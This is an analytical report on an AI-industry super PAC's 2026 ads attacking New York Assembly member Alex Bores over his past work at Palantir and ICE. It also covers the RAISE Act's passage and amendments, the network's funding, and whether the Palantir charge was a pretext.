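# Leading the Future's ads about Alex Bores's work at Palantir

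## Alex Bores, the RAISE Act and the super PAC that opposed him

Alex Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026 and lost. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political spending network financed by AI investors and executives, announced that it would work to defeat him, citing his sponsorship of the RAISE Act, a New York bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In January 2026 the network began running ads about Bores's earlier job at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. One of the network's backers had co-founded Palantir. People have since disputed whether the ads were accurate and whether Palantir had much to do with why the network ran them.

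Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in technology for nearly a decade before he joined the Assembly in January 2023 to represent the Upper East Side of Manhattan. In October 2025 he entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, where the long-serving Democrat Jerry Nadler was retiring. The seat is safe for Democrats, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose the next member. To keep Bores out of Congress, his opponents had to persuade Democratic voters in Manhattan.

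### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

Both houses of the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on 12 June 2025 (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Andrew Gounardes was the lead sponsor in the Senate and Bores in the Assembly. The Assembly text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists forty other members as sponsors. The first listed after Bores is Micah Lasher, who later ran against him for Nadler's seat.

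The bill covered very few companies. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also counted smaller models made by distillation, which means training on a frontier model's outputs or knowledge, if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing to do so. The duties applied to "large developers", those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on such training. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

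The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the theft gave evidence of increased risk.

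Besides requiring paperwork, the bill barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It did not define "unreasonable". The attorney general could seek a court order enforcing the act and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### What the governor signed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it through chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes these as changes that New York governors negotiate with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsor. The legislature then enacts the changes as a second law. In the approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate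 specificity".

Hochul's opening offer copied California's SB 53, a weaker law on the same subject, almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. New York also gained a dedicated office to oversee the law. But the sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing cost. Losing the cost test matters because some AI developers have raised billions from investors but have little revenue. City & State New York noted that the test would also have reached companies in China, which tend to have lower revenues.

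The chapter amendment, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June text and puts a new one in its place. The main differences are these:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
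| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the developer must publish a framework for handling the risk and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
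| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | 90th day after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Most of these changes weaken the act, and the cut in penalties is steep. The definition of an incident that must be reported within 72 hours also narrowed, so a theft of model weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. But the amended act is broader than the earlier version in a few places. The casualty threshold is lower, a model that evades its developer's control is now a listed source of catastrophic risk, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. Bores treated the outcome as a win, telling City & State New York that it "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

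Wright wrote in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, a CNN report from February 2026, that the RAISE Act would take effect in March. That was a fair reading at the time, since the ninetieth day after Hochul signed the act was 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027. Davis Polk and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) both confirm the later date. The primary was therefore over before the amended rules bound any developer.

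### How Leading the Future is built

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report the money it spends for or against candidates, known as independent expenditures, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its launch announcement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), described a group of federal and state super PACs working alongside 501(c)(4) organizations, nonprofits that can campaign on issues and generally do not have to name their donors. The super PACs would support candidates who shared the group's agenda and oppose those who did not, in primaries and general elections. New York was one of four states where the group planned to start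 work in 2025.

Leading the Future's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, come from opposite parties. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital strategy firm with mostly Republican clients, and ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. He had also advised Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* recounts that the crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 general elections, helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and got a friendlier Congress. Leading the Future set out to do the same for the AI industry.

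Wright found in FEC records that Leading the Future raised more than $50 million in the second half of 2025, nearly all of it from two sources. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the same amount. The other founding backers included the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, whose involvement led to a charge of hypocrisy. CNN later corrected its report to say that Palantir's current executives were not among the donors. The network's total has since passed $140 million.

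Leading the Future spends much of its money through affiliates. Think Big, which ran the Palantir ads against Bores, works in Democratic races and American Mission works in Republican ones, so the bipartisan fund can address each party's voters under a separate name. Leading the Future sent Think Big and American Mission $10 million each in the second quarter of 2026 and still had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A third affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, campaigns on policy.

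### The case for one federal standard

Leading the Future's leaders argue that Congress, not the states, should write the rules for AI. If every state passes its own AI law, a company that offers one model across the country has to comply with all of them. Moffatt and Vlasto call the result a "patchwork" and want Congress to replace it with "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Displacing state laws with a federal rule on the same subject is called preemption.

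Leading the Future cites competition with China as a reason for urgency. Its launch announcement promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told NOTUS that it would back leaders who would help the United States "win the race against China". Hunt told Wright more bluntly that some regulation comes from "fringe ideology" about AI risk and could bring a leading American industry to a halt. Vlasto told CNBC in 2026 that lawmakers had to settle the regulatory structure soon because the technology was young but spreading fast.

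The worry about conflicting state laws is reasonable, and it had some force against the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which had its own definitions, its own coverage test and a release ban that California lacked. It has less force against the amended act, which borrows most of its language from California. The amendment also lets the new state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of New York's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The China argument is harder to assess. The launch announcement gives no estimate of how much a safety protocol or a 72-hour report would slow an American developer, and the heaviest duties fall on companies with a lot of money. Ironically, the revenue test made the law easier on lower-revenue Chinese developers than the version the group attacked.

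The bigger gap is that these statements list goals for the national framework that would replace state laws, including creating jobs and protecting users, but no specific requirements. Either a federal law as strict as the June bill or one that required almost nothing would satisfy the demand for uniformity. Critics of the group assume it wants the weaker law.

### The announcement of 17 November 2025

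In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for The Nation, Bores recalls learning by phone on 16 November that he was the super PAC's target, as he and his wife were getting ready to celebrate their wedding anniversary. Moffatt and Vlasto announced this publicly the next morning. In CNBC's story, available as Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025), they accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country in AI. They called the RAISE Act a clear example of the state laws that would "slow American progress and open the door for China".

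The objections CNBC quoted were all about AI policy. The story mentions Palantir once, as the company Lonsdale co-founded. Bores also responded on AI policy, citing his computer science degree and saying that if his opponents were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business", they were telling on themselves. He used the attack to ask for donations that morning. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, congratulated him that day on becoming the super PAC's first target and also presented the fight as being over the RAISE Act.

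The network attacked Bores five months after his bill passed, while Hochul, who had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, was still deciding. The wider campaign for preemption was also growing. On 18 November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. Within a week of the announcement, CNBC (2025) reported, Build American AI was running ads for a national policy and organizing 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices. Congress had twice declined that year to block state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding them. Hochul signed the bill a week after that order, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This timing doesn't prove that the network meant to sway the governor, but the attack on Bores was part of a larger effort against state regulation.

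The network's first ads were on the same subject. Late in 2025 it released ads for congressional races in Texas and New York, which it described to CNN as the "opening phase" of its midterm effort. The New York ad attacked Bores for supporting AI regulation, according to NOTUS. In January 2026, about two months after the announcement and a month after the RAISE Act became law, Think Big began advertising to Manhattan Democrats about Bores's work at Palantir and about ICE.

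## What the ads said and what is known of Bores's work at Palantir

### From AI regulation to ICE

Think Big's December 2025 ad against the RAISE Act said "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025). According to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), the ad repeated the network's argument against a patchwork of state rules, warning that they would "crush innovation". Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles FEC filings, lists a payment of $118,350 on 10 December.

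The ad was unusually open about AI for the network. Gold noted in CNN's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the network's Texas ad praised a Republican as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI directly. Bores replied with a video in which he told the "AI billionaires" to "go have fun".

Six weeks later, on Friday 23 January 2026, Think Big reported spending $326,003 on a new television and digital ad about Bores, this time about his work at Palantir. The narrator said that Bores "made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE", and that he was "enabling ICE and powering their deportations while making bank". The ad briefly showed Bores's LinkedIn page. It also included the lines "he's running from his past" and "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

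ICE was a much better subject than AI policy for an attack on a Manhattan Democrat that month. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency. His rival Micah Lasher traveled to Minneapolis that weekend to join the protests, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*. Palantir was becoming a problem for other Democrats too. In a neighboring district, a different super PAC attacked Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir". Wright reported that in the Illinois Senate primary, Juliana Stratton attacked Raja Krishnamoorthi for taking donations from a Palantir executive.

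Transformer's tracker lists 19 more Think Big payments against Bores between 29 January and 27 March, but does not show which ad each one bought. By late February, mailers and television ads were calling Bores an "expert in hypocrisy", according to Saltonstall (2026) in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*. By June the attack had changed. During the first commercial break after a tense exchange in a televised debate, Think Big ran an ad claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores, Fortune (2026) reported. In another Fortune (2026) story, Vlasto explained the claim by saying that the AI company Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds were spending millions to elect Bores.

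### Palantir's contract and the two halves of ICE

ICE was a Palantir customer before Bores arrived and remained one after he left. Palantir's work for ICE during his time there is harder to determine, because two divisions of the agency do very different jobs. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) handles crimes such as trafficking, while Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) handles deportations.

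Palantir's contract was with HSI. In *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), an April interview on the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, Bores said the Obama-era work targeted human trafficking, drug trafficking and sometimes counterfeiting, "things that are not controversial". Early in Donald Trump's first term, Palantir said it would work with HSI and not with ERO. If Palantir had kept to that, an employee could have said, with some justification, that the company helped ICE catch traffickers and had no part in deportations.

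In 2017 The Intercept reported that ERO officers also had access to the case management system Palantir had developed for ICE, as City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* recounts. A contract with one division therefore didn't guarantee who would use the software or for what. Bores broadly accepts this. His understanding is that Palantir was not stopping the Trump administration from using its software for immigration enforcement. He doubts that the company built features specifically for deportations, but told Klein he "could be wrong about that".

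Staff objected well before the contract came up for renewal. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019), in the Washington Post, reported that more than 200 employees signed a letter about ICE to the chief executive, Alex Karp, in 2018. In August 2019, more than 60 signed a petition asking Palantir to give its ICE profits to charity. News of a new ICE contract came out the same month. *The Wayfair Effect Meets a Brick Wall at Palantir* (Casey) put the contract's value at $16 million for the first year and about $49 million in total if ICE used its options for two more years.

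### What Bores did at the company

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014. By the time he left in March 2019, he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. He told Klein that he joined because the company, in the Obama years, pitched itself as making government work better while protecting privacy and civil liberties.

Bores says he worked with civilian agencies: the Department of Justice, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (on tracking epidemics) and Veterans Affairs (on hospital staffing). The Justice Department project began under Obama and involved investigations of banks. When the Trump administration took over in early 2017, Bores says, he met the department's new leadership to ask what it wanted from Palantir. The contract covered three types of case, and both sides had to agree on each. The officials proposed the opioid epidemic,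 which he accepted, then violent crime, which he accepted as long as it wasn't "a dog whistle", and then civil immigration, which he refused. He says the project did no immigration work while he was on it.

This account favors Bores and rests on his word and his campaign's, but it is specific enough to check. The contract would show whether the clause about agreed case types exists, and the officials at that meeting could say whether he turned them down. Coverage of the race has not included the contract or an account from any of those officials.

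### Checking the ad against the record

Bores worked at Palantir and has never denied it, so the claim that he is "running from his past" is weak. He discussed the job in interviews in 2022, and the ad illustrated that past with his public LinkedIn page. When someone asked him online in October 2025 how much of his first-day fundraising came from people connected to Palantir, he answered that current employees had given $15,200, just over 1% of the total.

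The ad's figure for Bores's pay, "hundreds of thousands of dollars", is very likely right, though it looks like an estimate, since Vlasto was still asking Bores to disclose his compensation after the ad came out. Bores was at Palantir for about four years and four months, and anyone earning more than about $46,000 a year would have made over $200,000 in that time. The problem is that the narrator presents his whole Palantir income as payment for "building and selling the tech for ICE".

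Bores says that he never worked on the ICE contract and had no clearance for the project. His job title doesn't settle the question, because ICE is a federal civilian agency and a senior person on the "federal civilian side" could have dealt with it. But Think Big, which made the accusation, has not produced a document or a witness placing him on the contract. The evidence from inside the company tends to support Bores. Fast Company talked to two current and three former employees for *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*, and some of them thought that the ads misrepresented his record. Klein, who openly dislikes Leading the Future, told listeners that Bores did work for Palantir and that the rest of the attack was "not what you might call true".

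Bores is also named on a 2018 patent for a database system, which shows that he helped create technology Palantir owned. His campaign told City & State that Palantir used this software to read big banks' loan tapes (data files listing individual loans) for the Justice Department, and did not use it for ICE. The campaign is again the only source for this.

The patent matters because Palantir sells software platforms to many customers, then sends engineers to connect each customer's data on site. The data connections Bores built for the Justice Department would have stayed there, but a general feature he designed for one agency could have gone into a product that others used. A tool for reading loan files, for example, might be useful for reading other kinds of records. This is the most generous reading of "Bores' tech", and it isn't absurd. To support it, Think Big would have to show that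 something he built went into a shared product and that ICE used that product, but it has shown neither.

The narrator said in the present tense that ICE is powered by Bores's technology, although the ad ran in 2026, nearly seven years after he left Palantir. By May 2025 the Trump administration was using Palantir's tools to speed up its effort to deport a million people that year, WGBH (2025) reported. A viewer who heard "powering their deportations" in January 2026 would naturally think of those deportations. Some of the employees who spoke to Fast Company said that Palantir's approach to its ICE work has changed since Bores's time.

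The ad used a true fact about Bores's employer to make a claim about his own work that nobody has backed up. Think Big could have made a narrower ad that would have been hard to answer, saying that Bores spent more than four years at a company with an ICE contract, helped lead its government business, and stayed for well over a year after reports that deportation officers were using its software.

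### The cease-and-desist letter

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter over the weekend after the ad appeared, accusing it of "false and defamatory statements". It also sent letters to the television stations. US broadcasters may not censor a candidate's own ads, but they can refuse a super PAC's ad and can be sued over its contents, so they have some reason to heed a complaint. The campaign also complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday. Democratic strategist Lupe Todd-Medina, speaking generally, told City & State that campaigns send such letters when they think an ad has gone beyond gamesmanship into "outright lying".

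Bores's campaign was a little too sweeping in its letter when it called it false to say that he had "ever enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". The denial that he worked for ICE fits everything on the record. Whether he profited from supporting it depends on how broadly the phrase is read, since ICE was paying the company that paid his salary.

Vlasto did not back down, saying that Bores's record showed "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He called on Bores to disclose the products he had worked on, his clients, his pay, and whether Palantir had used any of those products in its work with ICE. Yet Think Big's ad had already told voters, as fact, that ICE ran on Bores's technology. If Vlasto had evidence for this, the obvious response to a defamation threat was to produce it, but he asked Bores for the information instead.

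City & State could not establish on 26 January whether any station planned to drop the ad. In February, Wright still described it in the present tense and mentioned no station that had withdrawn it. In April, Klein played a clip of it as one of the "endless attacks" that voters in the district might have seen.

### Did he quit over ICE?

The charge of hypocrisy depends more on why Bores left Palantir than on what he built there. He told Saltonstall that he now wants to "abolish, dismantle, and prosecute ICE", and he presents his resignation as proof that he means it. "I quit their company over its ICE contract," he said in a statement to CNN, "choosing principle over my career and millions of dollars."

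Bores left Palantir in March 2019, five months before the company and ICE renewed their contract that August, so he did not quit in response to the signing itself. In 2022 he said that he quit when the company "made the decision to renew without putting in safeguards that I was recommending". His campaign spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, gave City & State a weaker account in January 2026, saying he had thought a renewal was likely. In April he told Klein that executives had "made clear" to staff that they would renew without a ban on using the software for deportations, and that he then made plans to leave. These accounts can all be true, because a company can decide on a renewal months before anyone signs it. But an announced decision is a stronger reason to resign than a belief that renewal was likely, and no Palantir executive has publicly confirmed that such a decision was announced.

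His critics also have a point about how long he took to leave. The Intercept's report came out in 2017 and the staff letter to Karp in 2018. Kirsten John Foy of the civil rights nonprofit Arc of Justice argued that New Yorkers could not reject ICE while electing people whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it". Bores answers that employees without clearance for the ICE project couldn't easily see what was happening, and that people inside were pressing for the kind of contractual limit he had used at the Justice Department. Staying while that argument was open and leaving once he thought it was lost is a coherent position, but it is unclear how hard he pressed. When City & State asked how he had objected, he described only conversations with colleagues.

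Cass said that Bores gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to WGBH, Palantir asks most departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and few former workers criticize it in public. Bores has done so since at least 2022, which gives some indirect support to the claim that he didn't sign. The value of "millions of dollars" for the options is Bores's own figure, and neither his statement to CNN nor Cass's to City & State gave the size of the offer.

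On 13 February 2026, in the middle of the ad campaign, Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) challenged Bores's account of leaving Palantir. As Klein summarized it to Bores, the story reported that Palantir's human resources department had warned Bores about sexually explicit comments to a co-worker shortly before he left (Klein thought five days before), and that Bores had said in his exit interview that he was leaving because of burnout and too much travel.

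Bores denied that anyone had made a sexual harassment claim against him or that he left because of one. He said that he had repeated an odd story from a client's marketing presentation about how people use tissues, and that someone disliked it and went to human resources. According to Bores, the department had one conversation with him and dropped the matter, with no letter and no file. Whichever version is right, the complaint is a poor explanation for his resignation, because he left after lining up another job and five days is not long enough to find one. The job was at Merlon.ai, which sold anti-money-laundering software to banks, and he says that he had begun interviewing many months earlier.

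The exit interview is more damaging because it would be a record from when he left, whereas everything Bores has said publicly about his reasons for leaving comes from after he entered politics. But he says the Bloomberg reporter told him she did not have the notes and was relying on what Palantir executives had told her. Those executives have reasons to dislike a former employee who criticizes the company. Bores also says that colleagues have confirmed hearing him object to the ICE work, and that Palantir emailed and called a year later to ask him back.

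Bores was saying in 2022 that he left over the ICE contract, three years before Leading the Future existed, although he was already running for the Assembly and it was a useful thing for a Manhattan Democrat to say. ICE was probably part of why he left, but only his word supports the claim that it was the whole reason. Even if Bloomberg's account of the exit interview is accurate, people often give their employer the least awkward reason for quitting, and he could have been sick of the travel and also objected to the contract.

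## Was the Palantir charge a pretext?

Bores and his supporters say that Leading the Future attacked him over Palantir because of the RAISE Act. They could mean that the network hid its real motive, or that it was open about its motive but gave voters a different reason to reject him. Hiding the motive would have deceived the public about why the network was in the race. Campaigning on whatever issue moves voters is perhaps cynical, but it is legal and very common.

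### How open the network was

The public record doesn't support the idea of a hidden motive. Leading the Future named the RAISE Act when it announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, and Think Big's first ad attacked him over AI regulation. Think Big's website, an exhibit in Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), describes its mission as backing Democrats with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposing those without one. In NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future's network, says it judges candidates on their support for AI innovation, using a questionnaire and their public records.

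Vlasto brought up AI even while defending the Palantir ad. In his January statement to City & State accusing Bores of hypocrisy, he also said Bores wanted to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe). The day before the primary, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) quoted a mission statement from Leading the Future's network that was still entirely about AI.

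Bores wrote in The Nation that his opponents wanted to "make an example" of him. Secrecy would also have defeated that purpose, because the example would deter other politicians only if they knew why he was targeted.

The network was open about this with reporters, but a voter who saw only the Palantir ad would have had little chance of working it out. The lines that reporters quoted from the ad are about ICE and Palantir, and the name Think Big doesn't suggest a link to the AI industry. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same pattern in Texas, where AI super PACs with generic names mostly ran ads that never mentioned the technology, when polls showed that most voters were skeptical of it.

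NBC News noted that groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long campaigned on whatever matters most to the voters in a given race. Public First, the rival network that favors stronger AI rules and has received money from the AI company Anthropic, has done the same. Its Democratic affiliate defended Bores with an ad about right-wing billionaires who support ICE raids. In North Carolina, Public First promoted Representative Valerie Foushee as a progressive fighter on issues such as immigration raids.

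Strictly speaking, a pretext is a false reason given for an action. Think Big offered Palantir as a reason for voters to reject Bores, which is different from giving it as its own reason for opposing him. "Opportunistic" fits better, and Fast Company used that word to sum up the view of the five current and former Palantir employees it interviewed.

### The case that Palantir was never the reason

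The order of events is the best evidence for Bores's side. The network kept opposing him while its argument changed from AI to Palantir and then to corporate interests. If Palantir had been the reason, the network would probably have raised it in November, since his employment there was already public.

The network also has no immigration program, and its spending on Republicans makes it hard to believe that it objects to deportations. While Think Big was attacking Bores over ICE, American Mission was promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in a Texas congressional primary. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a site that tracks political spending, the network spent $37.6 million on races this election cycle, half of it to support Republicans. Bores was the only candidate the network spent money to defeat.

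Lonsdale gave a reason unrelated to immigration for backing the network. On CNBC in November, Wright reported, he complained of "crazy populists" and a "patchwork" of measures that would "break all of this", and added that "we can't let that happen".

Several of the Palantir employees agreed with Bores about the motive, telling Fast Company that they saw the ads as less about immigration enforcement than about politics within the tech industry. Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee*, a summary of the Fast Company article, adds that a former Biden administration official, speaking anonymously, thought the campaign was "almost certainly" a response to Bores's AI legislation. Employees also used a Slack channel to share campaign material they had received. One former employee mocked the idea that a founder would take a principled stand against the company's staff for the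 company's own choices.

These employees are useful witnesses to what Bores did at Palantir. They were guessing about the motive for the ads, since nothing suggests that any of them knew about Leading the Future's planning. They also had a personal reason to dislike the ads, which treated a job at Palantir as a disgrace. The views of five people who agreed to talk to a reporter don't show what most of the company thought.

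### The case that the question was fair

Vlasto's better argument was about Bores's own campaign. Bores wanted to abolish ICE and had called for the impeachment of Kristi Noem, who oversaw the agency as Homeland Security secretary. City & State wrote that he was positioning himself as the candidate most opposed to ICE. A candidate who does that should expect questions about having worked for more than four years at an ICE contractor. Bores also presents his career in technology as a qualification for regulating AI, and he spent nearly half of that career at Palantir. Voters could reasonably want to know what he did there, regardless of who raised the question.

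Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* describes a $1 million Think Big ad that used Bores's work at Palantir to call him a hypocrite for now wanting AI guardrails. Other reports say the Palantir ads called him a hypocrite over his position on ICE, so Axios may have merged two separate arguments.

People with no known connection to the network also raised Palantir, including Foy of Arc of Justice. Foy was probably not reacting to Think Big, because City & State covered his criticism before it reported on the Palantir ad, in an article that did not mention the ad. However, a connection has not been fully ruled out, because Foy did not answer when City & State asked whether he was working with another candidate or PAC in the race.

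Democrats elsewhere had to answer for much thinner connections to Palantir:

- In Illinois, the donations for which Stratton attacked Krishnamoorthi came to just over $29,000 since 2015. He replied that he had passed a donation from a Palantir executive on to migrant rights groups.
- In Colorado, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow promised tens of thousands of dollars to immigrant rights groups, after the Colorado Sun asked about years of donations from Palantir employees.
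- Shaw (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner, Palantir Critic, Took $37k From the Company's CEO*, reported that Karp had given to the Virginia senator's committees and state party. Warner had been publicizing his efforts to crack down on ICE's surveillance.
- Sludge's *Democrats Criticizing ICE Are Paying Consultants Tied to Palantir* (2026) extended the scrutiny to SKDK and Wavelength, two Democratic consulting firms whose parent company has a partnership with Palantir. An SKDK partner replied that neither firm used the tool in question.

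Bores would very likely have faced questions about Palantir even without Leading the Future. That makes the subject legitimate, but it doesn't explain why this network chose it. A group that wanted to keep Bores out of Congress because of the RAISE Act would also have chosen Palantir, as the subject most likely to hurt him.

### Lonsdale's donation and the charge of hypocrisy

Bores in turn accused the network of hypocrisy, because Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was helping to fund a group that attacked Bores for working there. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big.

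The FEC filings support Vlasto's account. American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which Lonsdale appears to control, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists no contribution from Lonsdale. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that nearly all of the $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October 2026 came from Leading the Future, and $500,000 came from Ron Conway.

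Lonsdale gave directly to American Mission, an affiliate, so his donation did not pass through the central fund on its way to Think Big. It was also small, about 0.5% of what donors gave the three super PACs in 2025. His regular giving to Republicans could explain why he chose American Mission. Citation Needed lists $125,000 from him to the Republican National Committee and $54,500 to the party's House campaign committee since the start of 2025.

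Vlasto's reply answers Bores if the complaint is that Lonsdale paid for the ad, but it is weak if the complaint is that Lonsdale and the people behind the ad are political partners. Vlasto helps lead Leading the Future and is Think Big's treasurer. The two affiliates' mission statements are almost the same apart from the name of the party, and Leading the Future sent each of them $5 million on the same day, 15 December 2025. At the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) named Lonsdale as a backer of the whole network. A donation to one affiliate can also free up Leading the Future's money for the other, although $250,000 can't have freed up much and the equal transfers give no sign that it did.

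Bores and others have overstated the Palantir connection, however. As CNN's correction noted, the company's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors. Karp and Peter Thiel, another Palantir co-founder, each gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 to separate committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress. One co-founder did back Leading the Future's network, and the donation on record went to its Republican affiliate, but that does not make the network "Palantir-backed."

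Bores blurred the distinction between Palantir and people associated with it when he told Fast Company that the co-founder of Palantir "started a Super PAC", and again when he told CNN that "they" had profited from the ICE contract and were "using those funds" to attack him. The filings don't show that any of the network's money came from Palantir's work for ICE. The title of Klein's April interview, a question about why "Palantir and OpenAI" were scared of Bores, also named the companies, while the filings list people associated with them.

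Bores's charge of hypocrisy would be stronger if he said less about Lonsdale and more about the network's Republican candidates. Think Big's narrator warned Manhattan that "ICE is in our communities" while American Mission was spending money to elect supporters of the president who had sent ICE there. Leading the Future could reply that it is a single-issue group that works with allies in either party and has no position on immigration. That would be a fair defense of its spending, but the group would also be conceding that immigration was not its reason for opposing Bores.

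### Why the motive doesn't settle the facts

Leading the Future's motives don't determine whether the accusations in its ads are accurate. Bores worked at Palantir for more than four years, even if the group cared only about the RAISE Act. Think Big has no evidence that his technology powers ICE, and it would still have none if Vlasto sincerely wanted to abolish the agency.

The ad was right about where Bores had worked and roughly how much he had earned, but that doesn't vindicate the network's motives either. Think Big could have used those facts whether or not it was worried about immigrants.

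Motive matters somewhat in deciding how far to trust a claim made without evidence. Think Big asked voters to take its word that Bores built technology for ICE, and it had its own reasons for wanting him to lose. That is a good reason to ask for documents before believing the claim, but not enough to conclude that the claim is false. The same caution applies to Bores's account of his own work.

### What evidence would bear on motive

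Records of internal planning would be the most direct evidence of whether the charge was a pretext. Filings show that Leading the Future paid Schoen Survey Research $89,000 for polling on 28 October 2025, about three weeks before it announced its campaign against Bores. They don't list the poll's subject. If the poll tested attacks on Bores in Manhattan, its questions and results would show whether the network was already considering Palantir as a line of attack and whether it expected the AI message to fail. Any polling between the December and January ads could explain the switch.

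Think Big's own research is harder to trace. The Campaign Legal Center found that by the end of April 2026, almost 97% of Think Big's spending, including payments for research and polling, had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, a company formed in Delaware in October 2025 with no other known client. The complaint alleges that Lantern is a shell that conceals the vendors who did the work. This allegation is about disclosure law, not Bores's record, but if it is correct, the people who could explain how the Palantir ad came about don't appear in Think Big's filings.

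The candidate questionnaire that Hunt mentioned would be a simpler test. If its questions cover only AI, the network doesn't consider immigration when judging candidates. Vlasto's position would be much more credible if it includes questions for Democrats about ICE or their ties to ICE contractors.

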